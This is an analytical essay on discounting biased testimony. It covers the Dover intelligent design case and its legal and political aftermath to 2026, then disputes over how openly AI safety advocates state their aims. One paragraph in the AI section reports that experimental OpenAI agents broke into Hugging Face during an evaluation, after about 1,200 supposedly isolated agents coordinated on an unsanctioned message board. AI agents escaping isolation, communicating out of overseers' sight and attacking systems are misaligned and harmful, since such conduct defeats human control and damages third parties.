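The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. A school board member thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory in the science textbook has a serious flaw. She can't judge the science, so she asks an adviser, who reports that there is one. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now assign:

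P(flaw | report) = P(report | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(report)

She should ask in what share of the cases where she would hear such a report the flaw is real. Suppose there are 100 theories like this one, of which 20 have a serious flaw. A neutral adviser reports a flaw in 90% of the flawed theories and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 18 correct reports and 8 false alarms, so his report should raise her estimate of the chance that this theory is flawed from 20% to 18/26, or 69%.

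Another adviser wants the theory out of the schools for reasons of his own. He reports a flaw in 95% of the flawed theories and 60% of the sound ones, because he can usually find some fact that looks awkward. He makes 19 correct reports and 48 false alarms, so his report should raise her estimate only to 19/67, or 28%.

If he conceals his aim, she will take him for a neutral adviser and put the probability of a flaw at 69% when she should put it at 28%. Once she finds out, she should lower her estimate to 28%, which is still a little higher than where she began. His motive removes most of the weight from his testimony, but it is not evidence that the theory is sound. If she then asks an unconnected scientist who is as reliable as the neutral adviser, and he confirms the flaw, her estimate should rise to 78%.

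People also start from different estimates. *Nagel and Intelligent Design* (2010), a journal article about Nagel's paper, quotes his admission that his general outlook, not evidence, keeps him from regarding divine intervention as a possibility. He thought a believer in God could quite reasonably take the design hypothesis seriously, given serious scientific reasons to doubt evolution. A believer and an atheist who hear the biased adviser will end up with different estimates, but they should give his report the same low weight.

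The size of the discount depends on where the motive came from. DeWolf and colleagues mention Antony Flew, a British philosopher who gave up atheism because, he said, research on DNA had persuaded him that there was a designer. Flew's belief came from the argument, so there is little reason to suspect him of bending the argument to suit it. Jonathan Wells had resolved to destroy Darwinism before he began his doctorate in biology, so a listener should be more careful with his choice of facts. Concealment can increase the discount, because someone who hides his aim may also leave out inconvenient facts. But people also hide their aims for reasons that have little to do with the facts, such as fear of prejudice.

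Motives also matter when the listener has to decide on a policy, because they help predict what people will do with it. Monton came to favour teaching intelligent design in science classes, without preaching, as an example for pupils to test against scientific method. In *Seeking God in Science*, a review of Monton's book, Sarkar objected that Monton had cut the idea off from its history as an attempt to bring theology into American science lessons. Young agreed with Monton in principle but said he was "dead wrong" in practice, since many teachers would not present the theory as a mistake and many parents would object to those who did. Nagel wanted "noncommittal discussion" in schools, and Aikin, Harbour and Talisse (2010), in *Evolution, Intelligent Design and Public Education*, answered that his proposals did not fit his own conclusions. Sarkar and Young were predicting what would happen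 in real classrooms, and the Wedge Document is fair evidence on that question.

The same discount applies to the other side. A reader who learns that Forrest served on the board of a secular humanist association should wonder what she left out. DeWolf and colleagues complained that her book recorded the movement's religious activities and ignored its scientific ones, which is the kind of omission to look for in a writer with her commitments. But her testimony consisted largely of other people's published words, and the school board's lawyers could present any research she had passed over. Behe's admission about the peer-reviewed literature suggests there was little to present.

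## What exposure cost intelligent design, 2005–2026

In November 2005, days after the trial ended and six weeks before Jones ruled, eight Dover board members who supported the intelligent design policy stood for re-election. All eight lost to challengers who opposed it, as Cavanagh reported in *U.S. Judge Rules Intelligent Design Has No Place in Science Classrooms* (2005). By then residents had been able to read about the church collection and the sixty books. They had also lived through a year of quarrels and a trial that drew reporters from around the world, and some may simply have wanted the dispute to end.

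The newly elected board agreed with the parents and did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it bound nobody outside the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Discovery Institute officials took some comfort from this, according to a spring 2006 Seattle Times article, *Seattle's Discovery Institute scrambling to rebound after intelligent-design ruling*.

In early 2006 Ohio's state board reversed its 2004 vote for a lesson plan critical of evolution. Bruce Chapman, the institute's founder, said some board members thought the Dover case had settled the issue, although Ohio had never required intelligent design and a Pennsylvania trial judge had no authority there.

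Ohio is the best available test of what hurt the movement. The Wedge Document had been public the whole time, but it had not been enough on its own to change the board's vote. The main change between the two votes was that a federal judge had ruled against intelligent design and criticized "teach the controversy." Board members could now imagine losing a lawsuit. The ruling may also have made the evidence of motive more believable, because it now came from a judge appointed by President Bush instead of from Barbara Forrest. That effect is hard to separate from the fear of a lawsuit.

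Chapman called Dover "a disaster in a sense, as a public-relations matter", because opponents could now say that a judge had settled the question. Stephen Meyer was more cheerful, saying that the ACLU had sued to keep a few pupils from hearing about intelligent design and had made sure that the whole world heard about it. Both men blamed the Dover board for using the movement's vocabulary to bring religion into school. The institute also published a 123-page book attacking the decision.

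### Allies who wanted more God

Some of the harshest comments came from the movement's own side. Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, told his listeners that intelligent design's promoters believed in the biblical version of creation and were using the theory to "sneak it into the curriculum" and make it less offensive to liberals. Forrest and the secularist websites had been making the same accusation for years, mostly to people who already agreed with them, but Limbaugh's audience had much more reason to believe it from him.

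Limbaugh did not object to the religious aim, and neither did the other conservatives The Seattle Times quoted. Paul Chesser, an editor at a free-market think tank in North Carolina, asked in a column called "Cowering Christians" why people who fought to keep Christ in Christmas used "weak dodge-and-parry tactics" when teaching children how life began. Hugh Ross, who considered himself an ally of the institute, ran a group that defends old-earth creationism. He said the institute's middle course made both its theology and its science weak, and advised it to admit that the designer was God. The columnist Cal Thomas concluded that religious conservatives were wasting their time trying to make a secular state reflect their beliefs.

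With a moderate framing, the more committed supporters accept a weaker message in return for a better chance of winning. After Dover, they knew that the weaker message could lose too. Even Richard Thompson, whose law center had defended the board, thought the institute's distinction between its fellows' faith and its scientific conclusions might be too subtle. "You can be so nuanced people lose the point," he said. The distinction had not kept religion out of the trial, where Michael Behe testified that he believed the designer was God and Scott Minnich said much the same.

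The older creationist organizations also backed away from intelligent design after the trial, according to NCSE, which opposes both groups. The institute carried on. A critic in the online discussion *20 Years Ago, the Intelligent Design Movement's "Wedge Document" Was Exposed* complained that the institute was celebrating the thousandth signature on its statement of dissent from Darwin.

Republican state parties barely reacted at first. Eight had planks against evolution in their platforms in 2006, and eight still did in 2014, though North Dakota had replaced Oregon. By 2026 the number had fallen to four, according to NCSE's *Evolution in state Republican party platforms, 2026 edition* (2026). If Dover had embarrassed these parties, most of the change should have come sooner. Oklahoma's 2014 platform called for schools to include intelligent design and biblical creation, with the same funding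 and class time as evolution. Its 2025 platform still makes much the same demand, although the Supreme Court's 1987 decision on creation science forbids it.

### Bills that left out the name

After Dover, the movement's supporters in state legislatures mostly stopped asking for intelligent design by name. They sponsored "academic freedom" bills, which would allow but not require teachers to criticize supposedly controversial scientific theories. Scientific American's *Teaching Evolution Has a Bright Future in the U.S.* describes this as a third wave of attacks, following bans and equal-time laws, and says it began before the ruling. Meyer had recommended something similar to Ohio in 2002.

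Nicholas Matzke, a biologist who had once worked for NCSE, traced where the bills came from. His study appeared online in *Science* in December 2015 and in print the next month. He aligned the texts, coded their differences and ran the results through programs that biologists use on DNA, as he explained in Scientific American's *Antievolution Legislation Shows Descent with Modification*. The method works because people who copy a text also copy its peculiarities. If two bills share an odd phrase absent from all earlier bills, one sponsor probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third bill. With enough such phrases, the programs can reconstruct the bills' family tree.

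NCSE's *Matzke's Kitzmas tree* counts seventy-five bills and policies, though other accounts of Matzke's study give a lower figure. Matzke traced them to a series of Alabama bills from 2004 and 2005. Two main lines came from these, the "academic freedom acts" and the "science education acts". According to Portside, a political news site, the second line almost completely replaced the first after Ouachita Parish, a Louisiana school district, adopted a policy of the second kind in 2006.

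The science education acts covered subjects besides evolution, which gave them a legal advantage. Jones had faulted the Dover board for singling out one theory for a warning. A bill that also covers climate change is harder to attack on that ground, whatever its sponsor's main concern.

Matzke found that legislators seemed to copy bills that others had recently proposed or passed. The bills seldom mentioned creationism, but he could tie most of them to it through their text or their sponsors' remarks. "Creationism is getting stealthier in the wake of legal defeats," he said in a summary by NIMBioS, the research institute where he had worked. The family tree is solid evidence of copying, since anyone can compare the wording, but weaker evidence of motive, because campaigners of every kind circulate model bills. The ancestral Alabama bills predate the ruling, so Dover can't have produced the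 strategy. It probably made the strategy more attractive by showing what could happen to a policy that named intelligent design.

Few of the academic freedom bills passed. NCSE's *Anti-Science Education Legislation* counts at least sixty bills and two laws, in Louisiana in 2008 and Tennessee in 2012. Matzke's list of successes also includes Mississippi. Louisiana, which had lost the creation-science case in 1987, now had a law that permitted criticism of evolution without requiring schools to teach any alternative.

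The West Virginia Legislature went further with *Senate Bill 280* (2024), which forbids school officials to stop a teacher from answering pupils' questions about "scientific theories of how the universe and/or life came to exist". An earlier version was an intelligent design bill. Branch (2024) reported in *West Virginia's former "intelligent design" bill becomes law* that Amy Grady, the lead sponsor and a teacher, said in January 2024 that the bill would protect the teaching of intelligent design. Newsday (2024) reported that supporters presented the law as a defence of free exchange in science classes, while opponents called it too vague. A teacher who relied on Grady's interpretation would be taking a risk, because the law protects answers about scientific theories, and the only federal judge to hold a full trial on the question found that intelligent design isn't one.

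Other legislators have gone back to naming it:

- **Oklahoma, 2024.** Three bills died in committee on February 29. One would have required anyone who taught evolution to teach creationism or intelligent design as well, as Branch describes in *Three "intelligent design" bills die in Oklahoma* (2024).
- **North Dakota, 2025.** A bill to put intelligent design into the state's science standards lost in the Senate by 22 votes to 25, according to Branch (2025), in *North Dakota's "intelligent design" bill defeated*. The state's school boards association had testified against it.
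- **Arizona, 2026.** A bill requiring intelligent design wherever schools taught evolution died in committee in February. Its sponsor, David Farnsworth, had called the term "just another word for creationism" and said he would have preferred the older word, as Branch (2026) reports in *Intelligent design" bill dies in Arizona*.
- **Oklahoma, 2026.** Another mandatory bill died on March 5, according to NCSE's *Oklahoma's mandatory "intelligent design" bill dies* (2026). A milder one about the "strengths and weaknesses" of theories died three weeks later, according to NCSE's *Strengths and weaknesses" bill dies in Oklahoma* (2026).

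Farnsworth conceded what the parents' lawyers at Dover had spent weeks proving. His bill and every other bill on this list failed, while West Virginia's passed once it no longer contained the words "intelligent design". That is only one success, and the law is much more modest than the other bills. But twenty years after Dover, leaving the name out seems to help a bill pass, even when its sponsor tells reporters what it is for.

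### The same evidence in court today

Grady's remark would have worried a lawyer in 2005, but it matters less now because the Supreme Court has abandoned the Lemon test, under which a law with a religious purpose was unconstitutional.

*Teaching Evolution After Kennedy and Mahmoud* (Gouzoules 2026) describes how the Court did this in two steps. In 2019 the Court allowed a large First World War memorial cross, built in 1925, to stay on public land. Justice Samuel Alito wrote as if the Court had already moved from Lemon to a more modest approach that looked to history. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about a football coach who prayed, Justice Neil Gorsuch made the change explicit and called Lemon abstract and ahistorical.

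Judges must now consult history, which is hard to apply to biology lessons. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, nearly seventy years after the First Amendment was ratified, so the founding generation had no view on whether a school board could refer pupils to an intelligent design textbook like *Of Pandas and People*.

Older decisions still bind the lower courts if they survive. *Epperson*, the 1968 Arkansas case, did not rely on *Lemon*, which came three years later. The Court held that a state may not remove a theory from its schools for conflicting with a literal reading of the Bible. That rule depends on the state's reason, so evidence of motive should still count against a board that cuts evolution from its biology course.

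The Dover board had added intelligent design rather than cut evolution, which makes the case more like *Edwards*, which the Supreme Court decided under the Lemon test. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) declined to follow another precedent based on that test. It upheld the Texas law that puts the Ten Commandments in classrooms, although the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Kentucky law in *Stone v. Graham* (1980). The majority reasoned that *Stone* applied Lemon, which the Supreme Court had since "jettisoned". Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Circuit OKs Texas Ten Commandments Classroom Law* (2026) reports that the vote was nine to eight. In a related case from Louisiana, Judge James Ho had written that *Stone* "turns entirely on" Lemon, according to Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog. A judge who holds that view could make much the same argument about *Edwards*.

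Gouzoules, a law professor at the University of Missouri, expects creationist laws to keep losing in court, at least for now. He points out that even people who reject a strict separation of church and state generally agree that government may not favor one religious viewpoint over others. Many churches accept evolution, so a law that promotes creationism favors some believers over others. The bishops who sued Arkansas in 1981 could have made the same argument.

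If courts accept this reasoning, the drafts of *Pandas* would still be powerful evidence, because they connect the textbook to a particular doctrine of creation. The Wedge Document would be much less useful, because Jones relied on it mainly for the endorsement test, which is also gone. Buckingham's talk of a man on a cross would still help the parents, though it might no longer be enough to win the case. The parents would probably still win in most federal courts today, but their lawyers would have to spend more time on what intelligent design is and less on what the board wanted.

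The Supreme Court may soon settle part of this. The school districts in the Texas case filed their brief against review on November 10, 2026 (Supreme Court, *No. 26-257*, 2026). The justices will probably decide next year whether to take the case (Schneider, *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year to decide whether to*, 2026). The state's incoming attorney general has said he would not defend the law.

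Parents who object to evolution have also gained a new argument. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with storybooks that had gay and transgender themes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the teaching of evolution could be next. Gouzoules thinks schools could lawfully refuse such requests in high school biology, where evolution is hard to separate from the rest of the course. But he expects many schools to play the subject down to avoid trouble. That would be hard to challenge in court, because a school that quietly drops a topic may leave no record of why.

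### Teachers and the public

Political scientist Eric Plutzer and his colleagues surveyed public high school biology teachers in 2007 and 2019, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Only 67% of schools teach evolution is 'settled science'* reports the results. The share of teachers who endorsed both evolution and creationism as scientifically valid fell from 23% to 12%. The share who endorsed only creationism fell from 8.6% to 5.6%, and the share who endorsed neither fell from 18% to 15%. The remaining 67% in 2019 taught evolution as settled science without creationism as an alternative, up from about half in 2007.

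This is a big improvement, and better state science standards are a likelier cause than Dover. The Next Generation Science Standards, released in 2013 and adopted by about twenty states by the time of the report, make evolution a core idea of biology. Dover may have contributed, since a teacher who had read about the case would know that presenting creationism as science was risky, but the first survey took place two years after the trial, so it can't show how teachers behaved beforehand. Teachers were also describing their own lessons, and some may have become more careful about what they admitted to.

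A few teachers ignored the courts. John Freshwater, who taught eighth-grade science in Ohio, had been under orders since 1994 to keep religious doctrine out of his classes, but Gouzoules reports that he was still teaching creationism and intelligent design in 2008. Ohio's supreme court upheld his dismissal in 2013 on grounds of insubordination.

The best record of public belief comes from Gallup, which has asked Americans the same question since 1982. It offers three statements about the origin of human beings. In the first two, people developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life, either with God guiding the process or with God having no part in it. In the third, God created them "pretty much in their present form" within the last 10,000 years or so. These are some of the results from Gallup (2024):

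| Poll | God created humans in present form | Evolved, with God guiding | Evolved, God had no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 47% | 40% | 9% |
| November 2004 | 45% | 38% | 13% |
| May 2006 | 46% | 36% | 13% |
| May 2012 | 46% | 32% | 15% |
| May 2014 | 42% | 31% | 19% |
| June 2019 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| May 2024 | 37% | 34% | 24% |

The trial took place between the second and third polls in the table, and the share choosing the creationist answer changed by one point. The 2024 poll reached 1,024 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of four points. Two polls of that size have to differ by nearly six points before the difference is likely to be real, so these figures rule out a large effect of the trial but not a small one. Most of the decline came after 2012. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* connects the long-term trend with the decline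 of religion in the United States and doesn't mention Dover.

Jon Miller and colleagues found a change in the same period when they asked whether human beings had developed from earlier species of animals. Acceptance became a majority position after 2014, according to NCSE, whose deputy director was one of Miller's co-authors. The combined share choosing either of Gallup's two evolution answers also rose after 2014. It was 51% in 2004, 50% in 2014 and 58% in 2024.

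Small changes in wording can shift the results a lot. In August 2005, just before the trial, Gallup asked about each theory separately and found that 58% of Americans thought creationism was definitely or probably true and 55% thought the same of evolution, so at least 13% must have accepted both. In July 2026, 39% of Americans in an online poll said humans were created in their present form, according to Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026). That figure can't extend Gallup's series, or show the small rise since 2024 that it seems to, because Research Co. let people say that humans "definitely" or "probably" evolved, as NCSE's *A new poll of Canadians and Americans on evolution and creationism* (2026) explains.

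None of these polls included a question about the trial, the Wedge Document or the Discovery Institute. Someone who decided in 2005 that the institute was dishonest could have kept believing in Genesis and given Gallup the same answer as before. The polls rule out a sudden collapse of creationism after Dover, but they can't show whether the institute lost the public's trust.

### Scoring the document's targets

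The most detailed assessment of the Wedge Document's targets comes from NCSE, whose staff had spent years working against those targets. Josh Rosenau wrote it about ten years after the five-year deadline, which gave the Discovery Institute's Center much longer than planned to meet them.

| Five-year target | Result, according to NCSE |
|---|---|
| A major public debate with Darwinists | Some staged events, but no lasting debate |
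| Thirty books on design and its cultural implications | Missed, unless one counts very generously |
| A hundred academic or technical articles | About 75 on the Center's own list, most of them not in credible journals |
| A cover story in a major news magazine, and favourable coverage | Some cover stories, but little favourable coverage |
| Ten states with design theory in their curricula | None |
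| Ten fellows at major universities | A couple at the University of Texas at Austin and some at Baylor |
| Two universities where design is the dominant view | None |
| Active movements in Israel, Britain and elsewhere | A small British group |
| Better poll results on sexuality, abortion and belief in God | Support for same-sex marriage rose, views on abortion held steady and belief in God fell |

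Rosenau judged the Center's results strictly. The Center had wanted one major debate by 2003, and the one before Ohio's state board in 2002 surely qualifies. It also got the magazine covers it wanted. But the most important failures, in the states and the universities, are easy to check and don't depend on his opinion of intelligent design. Even counting the permissive laws in Louisiana, Tennessee, Mississippi and West Virginia, the Center reached only four of the ten states it sought, and none of those laws requires schools to teach design. Paul Nelson's book for the University of Chicago Press, announced in the document, had still not appeared fifteen years later.

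Exposure can explain only some of this. The scientific targets were in trouble well before Dover, as William Dembski admitted in 2002, and no judge prevented the fellows from doing experiments. But the movement was making progress toward its target for the states until 2005, and Ohio's reversal shows that the ruling did real damage.

Before the trial, the institute judged that it had reached or exceeded many of the five-year targets. Its associates have since played the document down. In the *20 Years Ago* discussion, Nelson called it "a historical curiosity, nothing more". Ann Gauger said it overstated the institute's current policy and that her colleagues "no doubt wish it had never been written". She was speaking for herself, but her response differs sharply from the institute's earlier reply, "So what?"

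The twenty-year goals, which included making intelligent design the dominant view in science, were due in about 2018. Rosenau offered to bet a bottle of single-malt scotch that the Center would fail, and it fell far short. In 2025, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2355* still proposed that the state supply teachers with materials showing that intelligent design was "a viable scientific theory".

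## Moderate framing in AI safety advocacy and the accusations against it, 2023–2026

AI safety advocates have had their own dispute about how much of their aims to reveal, and it began inside the movement. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay accusing many fellow advocates of hiding what they really wanted.

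They had discussed pauses and moratoriums with safety researchers, investors, politicians and others, and kept hearing the same reasoning. It would be great to stop progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but this was not feasible, and anyone who proposed it would look extreme and lose influence over smaller measures. The sensible course, they were told, was to argue for what seemed feasible and be "tactical" about the rest, while avoiding outright lies.

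Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to meet safety standards before it builds or releases more capable models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour believed that many people who praised these policies in public privately thought that all work toward AGI should already have stopped, and that continuing it carried a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. This silence hurt campaigners who asked for a stop, because people kept telling them that they were a minority even among safety advocates.

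This is testimony from two campaigners about private conversations. They gave no count, and the only person they named as staying silent was Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. But the people who replied mostly disputed the word "lying", or the beliefs that the essay attributed to others, rather than the practice. One of them, who had interviewed policy workers while evaluating a grant, thought many policy workers talked to officials about AI helping someone make a biological weapon because that was easier to take seriously, although they worried more about AI taking over. Alfour later reported that someone defending the practice had told him, "I plan to keep continuing to not state my most relevant opinions in public." Moderation did happen, but nobody has measured how common it was.

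### Whether selective emphasis is lying

Leahy and Alfour defined lying to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". A reader named Daniel objected that most people would call this misleading, or at worst a lie by omission, and that calling it lying forced the other side to defend lying before anyone had discussed the facts. He wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass isn't being dishonest unless she misstates her preference elsewhere. Similarly, a person might think that a perfect society would pause AI but that scaling policies were still worth having in this one.

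Daniel is right about the wage campaigner, but it helps her that everybody can guess she would take more than she asks for. A legislator who hears a researcher praise a scaling policy has no particular reason to suspect that he would rather see the whole industry stop. His omission is therefore more misleading than the campaigner's, even if his intentions are no worse.

Others replied that Leahy and Alfour were wrong about what the people they accused believed. Christiano wrote that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another participant thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce the risk to below 5%, partly by stopping development when that looked necessary, and so was not hiding a wish for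 an immediate halt. A third would have pressed a magic button to stop AGI for fifty years but did not think a general government pause would be good policy.

The last of these answers exposes a weakness in the declaration Leahy and Alfour wanted people to make, that "in a saner world" all progress toward AGI would stop. A person can sincerely sign that sentence and still oppose every pause bill in Congress, so a legislator could not tell from it how the signer wants her to vote. One of the more sympathetic critics suggested that an organization state both its ideal policy and the one it is currently promoting, which would be more useful.

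Defenders of selective emphasis often added that an advocate would answer honestly if asked directly. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, what risk AGI posed and whether it was likely to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know and that it was a difficult question, then listed measures that would help in either case, such as outside testing. One participant in the dispute believed that Matheny was more worried than his answer suggested, and concluded that people in Washington stay evasive even under direct questioning. Another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. That is correct, since nobody does know, but a witness who is unsure of a probability can still tell a senator that it worries him.

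### What advocates said openly

In May 2023, five months before the essay, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not ask for any particular law. Because some of the best-known people in the field had already made the risk public, advocates who held back after that were mostly holding back the remedy they wanted.

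A few people had also demanded the remedy. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about twenty years, wrote in *Time* that governments should shut it all down. Leahy and Alfour named him and his colleague Nate Soares as the clearest examples of the "very few people" who consistently called for a stop.

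By 2025 this position had a mass audience, though Leahy and Alfour's acquaintances had thought it too extreme to say to a politician. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argued for an international halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it.

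### From the break-in to the resignation

Events in 2026 brought the argument to people who had never heard of either camp. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On July 28, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. These dates come from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper.

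On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a seven-post thread that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's announcement had when he left OpenAI in 2024. Coxon said he had left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

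Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour had called for the laboratories' safety staff to say almost exactly this in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan that still involved building more capable systems.

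Coxon told Fox News viewers the next evening that people were "begging" for regulation (interview in Shea (2026), *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*). The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described shock waves through the AI industry "and far beyond", and people then began asking who was backing him.

### Five accusations

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported on September 16. Others tried to supply the evidence:

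- Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has worked for decades on building AGI, wrote about Coxon's past, as Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*.
- A Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote a memo about effective altruism (EA), which Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained for Axios.
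- A group that campaigns against online censorship published Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026).
- Wang investigated the open letter and its organizers.
- Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a public relations firm was working for Coxon. A summary of its report is in SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post on a conservative forum.

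| Source | The accusation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Coxon followed an effective altruist plan for handling the media | Funding, personal ties, timing |
| Curi and Caputo | EA "built the AI-doom pipeline", with Amodei at its foundation (the adviser's memo) | Personal ties |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | Supposedly neutral safety experts want to oversee AI and what it can say | Funding, personal ties |
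| Wang | Effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown | Funding, personal ties, timing |
| SmokingJoe | Coxon had professional publicity help after denying that he worked with outside groups | Unnamed sources, who contradict a public statement |

### Money and careers

Goertzel found that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022, before he worked on large language models, Coxon received a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, put the scholarship at $20,159, but Goertzel called the exact amount "online gossip" because he could no longer find public records of individual recipients. He also pointed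 out that 80,000 Hours, EA's career-advice organization, had for years told ambitious young people to join the leading laboratories and change them from within.

If all of this is right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he ever trained a model. A listener who took him for an ordinary programmer frightened by what he saw at work should discount his alarm somewhat, because some of it predated the job. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that he was technically very good, so the complaint is about how Coxon and the press told his story.

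Coxon's claims about the companies are easier to check, since Hubinger and Amodei were in a position to deny them and largely agreed. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Hubinger had worked in AI safety research for years and some critics think Anthropic would gain from regulation. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reported the suspicion that the safety push would sideline American companies that favour open models, which anyone can download and run. But a chief executive doesn't usually concede that much to an employee who has just accused his company of gambling with people's lives.

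Wang's longest chain of ties concerns the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, whose organizers acknowledged support from "two independent nonprofits", Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang traced Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to EA. Hedley had been on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Adler had donated to a political action committee that got most of its money from Public First, a group funded mainly by Anthropic. For Encode, Wang used its published list of supporters.

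Hedley does have a long-standing tie to EA. The connection to Bankman-Fried is much weaker, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director. Adler's donation shows that he and Anthropic liked the same political committee. He had also worked on safety at OpenAI, which more simply explains his interest in a letter from laboratory employees. None of these facts is an instruction or a plan. Wang found most of them in profiles, forum pages and public filings that the people concerned had made no effort to hide.

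Wang also noted that Anthropic ranked second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among those to Jay Obernolte's. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an AI bill on the same day as Lieu. OpenSecrets, the website Wang used, combines donations from a company's employees and its political committee, so a high rank does not necessarily mean that the company's management chose the candidate. Lieu and Obernolte had also led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, so one would expect them to act first after a break-in by AI agents, and an AI company would most want good relations with them.

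The Foundation for Freedom Online argued instead that people who had tried to police speech on social media were moving into AI. Its main example was Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 had sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Donald Trump or simply restoring his account, including a seven-day delay on his posts. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising it on public participation in AI rules. The foundation also complained that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

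Ovadya's proposal was public, and a reader who dislikes it has a fair reason to distrust him on speech, but it has little to do with whether AI could escape human control. The foundation had a better argument about incentives. AI companies pay for evaluations, evaluators publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. People who invest in the laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. This conflict of interest is real and would be a good reason for outsiders to check METR's findings. But the companies themselves disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so an evaluator seeking work did not invent it.

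### The memo about effective altruism

The memo that Axios obtained began circulating in the White House in the week of September 21. An opponent of the AI safety movement wrote it about the movement, so it can't show what advocates say to each other in private.

The adviser presented EA as a cult-like fringe that put "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds above Americans. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare. The adviser listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds among the movement's causes, but did not tie them directly to Amodei. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, but did not link him to those causes. The evidence about Amodei consisted of personal connections, which the adviser called "The Anthropic knot". Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had supposedly helped build the EA network, and Daniela's husband had once led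 a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

Anthropic's leaders have played these connections down. Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." A reader could reasonably find this a little coy, given their close ties to the movement's founders and funders. The ties don't prove the denials false, since someone can marry into a movement and share many of its worries without accepting the label. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to distance itself from EA after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and a stronger one once the White House turned against the movement.

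But the company has been open about its belief that AI is dangerous. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in September 2026 he published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". His published views are much better evidence of whether he favours slowing AI down than his brother-in-law's former job.

### Timing and the report about public relations

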